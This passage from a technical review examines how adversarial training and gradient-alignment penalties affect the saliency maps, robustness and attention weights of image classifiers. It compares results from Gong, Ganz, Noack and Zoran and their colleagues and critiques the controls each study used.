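To get maps with connected regions, Gong and colleagues divide the image into patches and let the attacker change each patch by at most a fixed Euclidean length. Training against this attacker penalises the patch norm, which is the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the patches' gradients. For example, with four pixels in two patches, the gradients (3, 4 | 0, 0) and (3, 0 | 4, 0) both have an $\ell_1$ norm of 7, but their patch norms are 5 and 7, so the penalty favours keeping the gradient in one patch. Unlike alignment and the Gini index, the patch norm depends on which pixels are neighbours, but it favours compact blocks rather than contours. A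 third penalty, the elastic net, adds the squared Euclidean length to the $\ell_1$ norm and should make the pattern of the map more stable.

The table shows some of their results for EfficientNets (a family of convolutional networks) on ImageNette. Strength is the coefficient of the penalty, and DiffROAR is an average over nine percentages of pixels.

| Penalty on the gradient | Strength | Gini index | DiffROAR (percentage points) | Accuracy, unaltered images (%) |
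|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | – | 0.47 | 1.81 | 89.0 |
| $\ell_1$ norm | 0.01 | 0.57 | 2.95 | 90.5 |
| $\ell_1$ norm | 0.10 | 0.66 | 1.97 | 78.9 |
| Patch norm | 0.10 | 0.50 | 2.57 | 86.8 |
| Patch norm | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 83.8 |
| Elastic net | 0.01 and 0.05 | 0.57 | 3.24 | 87.7 |

Stronger $\ell_1$ penalties made the maps sparser, but DiffROAR was highest with the weakest penalty, so the sparsest map didn't mark the most informative pixels. This pattern resembles the peak that Srinivas and colleagues found at moderate robustness. All the differences in DiffROAR are small.

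The researchers also argue that their maps are sparse without losing fidelity. In one example, they measured how much the network's output fell when they removed the highest-ranked pixels, and divided this by the drop for the plain gradient to get a fidelity score. Zeroing the weaker values in a standard network's map raised its Gini index from 0.42 to 0.72 but cut its fidelity score to 17%. Elastic-net training gave a Gini index of 0.70 and a score of 100%. But the elastic-net map is the new network's plain gradient, so it scores 100% by definition, and the score shows only that nobody altered the map after computing it.

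A test on artificial pictures is more informative, because the researchers knew which pixels distinguished the classes and which only showed where the object was. A standard ResNet-34's map marked 44% of the distinguishing pixels, and the map from a robust elastic-net version marked 66%. Precision, the share of marked pixels that distinguished the classes, rose from 16% to 31%. The standard map was brighter on the rest of the object than on the distinguishing part. The robust map was brightest on the distinguishing part, especially along its boundary, which is a contour but not the outline of the whole object.

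Gong and colleagues also attacked the maps themselves, which Bhusal and colleagues' comparison did not do. On ImageNette, $\ell_2$ attacks changed the robust networks' maps much less than a standard network's, even when the standard network's maps were smoothed with SmoothGrad. Maps were also more similar across robust networks than across standard networks when the networks were trained from different random starting weights and with a tenth of the training data exchanged.

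Finally, they used the attacker to shift the map towards where experts look. On photographs of birds, they let the attacker make larger changes in places where experts had not looked, which discouraged the network from being sensitive there. The original maps covered the whole bird, whereas the experts often looked at the head. At the greatest strength, the overlap between the top 5% of pixels in the map and in the experts' gaze rose from 33% to 51%, while accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.0%. Trainers can therefore partly choose what a robust network's map highlights, for example by shifting its sensitivity from the whole bird to the head.

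Gong and colleagues got a result that conflicts with Ross and Doshi-Velez's. When they added the penalty directly to the standard loss, without adversarial training, the maps stayed unstructured. They attribute this to the difficulty of optimising such a loss. The task may also explain the difference, since Ross and Doshi-Velez used simple pictures of characters. But Srinivas and colleagues got more natural gradients from a direct penalty on CIFAR-10, so this approach can work on photographs.

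### Training for readable gradients

If readable gradients merely accompany robustness, producing them by other means should leave a network as fragile as before. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this by adding a second term to the usual loss:

$$L(x,y)+\lambda\sum_{c}\left[1-\cos\left(\nabla_x S_c(x),\,g(x,c)\right)\right].$$

Here $g(x,c)$ is a target image for the gradient of class $c$'s logit, and the cosine measures how closely the gradient's direction matches the target's. The network trains only on ordinary images.

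It is hard to find suitable targets without taking them from a robust network. Three of the researchers' methods take a representative image $r_c$ of the class and set the target to $r_c-x$, the change that would turn the photograph $x$ into $r_c$. The representative is either an arbitrary training image from the class, the average of all such images, or the one nearest to $x$. The fourth method uses a diffusion model trained on the same dataset, which can estimate the data score with and without a class label. The target is the score with the label minus the score without it. This difference equals $\nabla_x\log p(c\mid x)$, the gradient that, under the off-manifold account, an ideal classifier would have. The researchers compute it at a medium noise level because the two scores are almost identical at low noise and have little to do with the particular photograph at high noise.

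They first confirmed by eye that large targeted perturbations produced features of the target class, then measured accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Each cell in the table gives accuracy in per cent on unaltered images, under $\ell_2$ attack and under $\ell_\infty$ attack. The $\ell_2$ budget is 0.5, and the $\ell_\infty$ budget is 8/255, or 4/255 for STL, a set of larger photographs with only 5,000 training images.

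| Training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, vision transformer | STL, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 80.5 / 0.9 / 0.0 | 82.6 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 74.4 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Class-average targets | 81.4 / 47.3 / 11.2 | 79.0 / 13.7 / 0.2 | 70.7 / 58.9 / 33.7 | 58.9 / 19.9 / 2.8 |
| Diffusion targets | 78.6 / 55.4 / 24.0 | 85.8 / 61.0 / 22.1 | 74.8 / 66.0 / 43.5 | 55.9 / 29.3 / 8.2 |
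| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ | 86.8 / 60.8 / 19.6 | 72.8 / 43.0 / 8.1 | 55.0 / 46.0 / 23.3 | 58.1 / 30.5 / 8.0 |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ | 82.5 / 56.6 / 37.6 | 62.2 / 42.8 / 24.6 | 54.9 / 46.3 / 28.3 | 52.9 / 26.3 / 14.6 |

These effects are large for a method that uses no attacks. Networks trained with diffusion targets were nearly as robust as $\ell_2$ adversarially trained ones on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and clearly more robust on STL and with the transformer, where adversarial training did badly. The method also worked for VGG networks and for MLP-Mixer, an architecture without convolutions or attention. Increasing $\lambda$ made the class features more recognisable and the networks more robust. Adding the cosine term to $\ell_2$ adversarial training raised $\ell_2$ robustness on CIFAR-10 slightly, from 60.8% to 61.7%.

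The class-average targets are the least convincing as "readable" gradients. The average cat and the average dog are both colourful blurs, so $r_{\text{cat}}-x$ and $r_{\text{dog}}-x$ are nearly the same picture, a blur minus the photograph. Srinivas and Fleuret's observation about logits implies that a network could add a function with that gradient to every logit, which would greatly improve the cosines without changing any prediction. The diffusion targets largely prevent this, because their average over the classes, weighted by the classes' probabilities, is zero. That may be one reason they gave more robustness.

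### Better directions or just shorter gradients?

Training for readable gradients might make networks robust simply by shrinking their gradients. Ganz and colleagues point out that their cosine loss, unlike the penalties discussed earlier, does not depend on the gradient's length. But training with such a loss can still change the length, and they report no measurements of it.

The two-pixel classifiers from the off-manifold account, with weights (1, 10) and (1.98, 0.198), agree on every natural image. But a cosine term with a target along the line of natural images would favour the second, whose weights are a fifth as long. In this example, a better direction makes the classifier robust by shrinking its weights, so measuring their length wouldn't separate the two explanations.

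In *Training Deep Neural Networks for Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, Noack, Ahern and colleagues controlled for the effect of shrinking the gradient. They trained networks to match the gradient of the correct class's logit to a target map, and also penalised the gradient's length. Their best targets came from networks adversarially trained with $\ell_2$ budgets, and were either plain gradients or SmoothGrad maps with the weak values set to zero. The comparison targets were SmoothGrad maps from standard networks, and SmoothGrad maps from robust networks with the pixels randomly shuffled. Another control, Jacobian regularisation, penalises the gradients of all the logits and has no target. They attacked the networks with 40-step PGD.

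| Training | MNIST, unaltered (%) | MNIST, $\ell_\infty$ attack of 0.2 (%) | CIFAR-10, unaltered (%) | CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ attack of 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.5 | 9.3 | 95.0 | 0.7 |
| Shuffled robust maps | 97.3 | 54.4 | 85.7 | 29.2 |
| SmoothGrad maps of a standard network | 98.0 | 56.0 | 84.4 | 28.0 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 98.1 | 60.6 | 85.4 | 32.3 |
| Plain gradients of a robust network | 98.1 | 64.0 | 85.4 | 39.9 |
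| SmoothGrad maps of a robust network | 98.2 | 66.9 | 85.7 | 46.6 |
| Adversarial training (source of the robust maps) | 99.4 | 73.0 | 90.3 | 59.4 |

Shorter gradients seem to account for most of the gain in robustness. Shuffled maps have no recognisable content, yet training with them provided almost four fifths of the improvement over standard training on MNIST and about three fifths on CIFAR-10. The rest seems to depend on the content of the target maps. Jacobian regularisation produced shorter gradients than training with the robust maps did, but less robustness. When Noack and colleagues shuffled a growing share of the pixels, accuracy under attack fell even though the gradients became shorter.

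These controls still leave some doubt. Under Etmann and colleagues' formula, a penalty that shrinks both the gap between two logits and the gradient of that gap does not improve robustness, so controlling for gradient length alone is not enough. Shuffling a map removes its smoothness as well as its meaning, and shuffled maps were harder for the networks to match. A better control would be a target as smooth as a robust network's map but with nothing recognisable in it.

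The best targets came from adversarially trained networks, so the new networks may also have inherited their robustness. Noack and colleagues reply that the new networks sometimes did better than the source network. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of 0.25 on MNIST, the network trained on SmoothGrad maps was 41.2% accurate and the source 32.1%. But the source had been trained only against $\ell_2$ attacks, and it still did better in most tests. Ganz and colleagues' experiments avoid this circularity, so they are better evidence that the link runs in both directions. However, their diffusion model was trained to remove noise, so the targets may contain some information about which changes to ignore.

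Neither experiment shows that outlines in particular make a network robust. The diffusion targets contain features of a class, such as those of a horse, and the class-average targets are blurry. Testing the role of outlines would require training one network so that its gradients match edge drawings of the objects, training another with targets that mark the same number of pixels inside the objects, and comparing their robustness.

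### Where the attention weights go

All these maps show gradients. The model in *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models*, by Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues, has actual attention weights. A ResNet-152 turns the photograph into a 28 by 28 grid, with a "key" and a "value" at each position. A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, produces four queries per step. The model compares each query with all the keys and converts the results into weights that add up to 1. It then returns the weighted sum of the values to the recurrent network, which uses it to form the next queries. After up to 16 steps, the model outputs its prediction.

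The researchers trained the model on ImageNet against PGD attacks with randomly chosen target classes and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16/255. Under 1,000-step attacks, the version with 16 attention steps was 38.7% accurate and an adversarially trained ResNet-152 was 29.5% accurate. Both were above 70% on unaltered images. Using only two attention steps still raised accuracy under attack to 34.0%.

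In one illustrated attack, the model classified an altered photograph of an indigo bunting (a small blue bird) as a bloodhound. Some of the four attention maps stayed on the bird, while others moved to a group of branches in the background, where the perturbation had created something slightly like a dog. The researchers conclude that attacks can work by shifting the model's attention away from the main object.

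Attention weights sum to 1, so an attack that raises the weight on one part of an image lowers the weight on the rest. If a query matches the bird with a score of 2 and the branches with a score of 0, softmax gives the bird 88% of the attention. If the attacker raises the branches' score to 3, the bird's share falls to 27%, even though none of the bird's pixels have changed.

This example shows that adversarial training doesn't keep attention on the object under a successful attack. It can't show whether adversarial training made the attention more or less stable, because the researchers include no attention maps from a standard version of the model. Liu and JaJa's attention weights have the same limitation. An attention weight also measures only how much of a position's value enters the sum, not how much the answer depends on that position, so even a large weight has little effect if the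 value is close to zero.

There is little direct evidence on how adversarial training changes attention weights. Ganz and colleagues trained standard and robust vision transformers but examined how large perturbations changed the images, and Gavrikov and colleagues report only accuracies for transformers. Ganz and colleagues' transformers would suit a direct comparison because they share an architecture and a dataset. One could measure how much attention each model gives to the object, its boundary and the background, then block attention to each region in turn and see how the predicted class changes.
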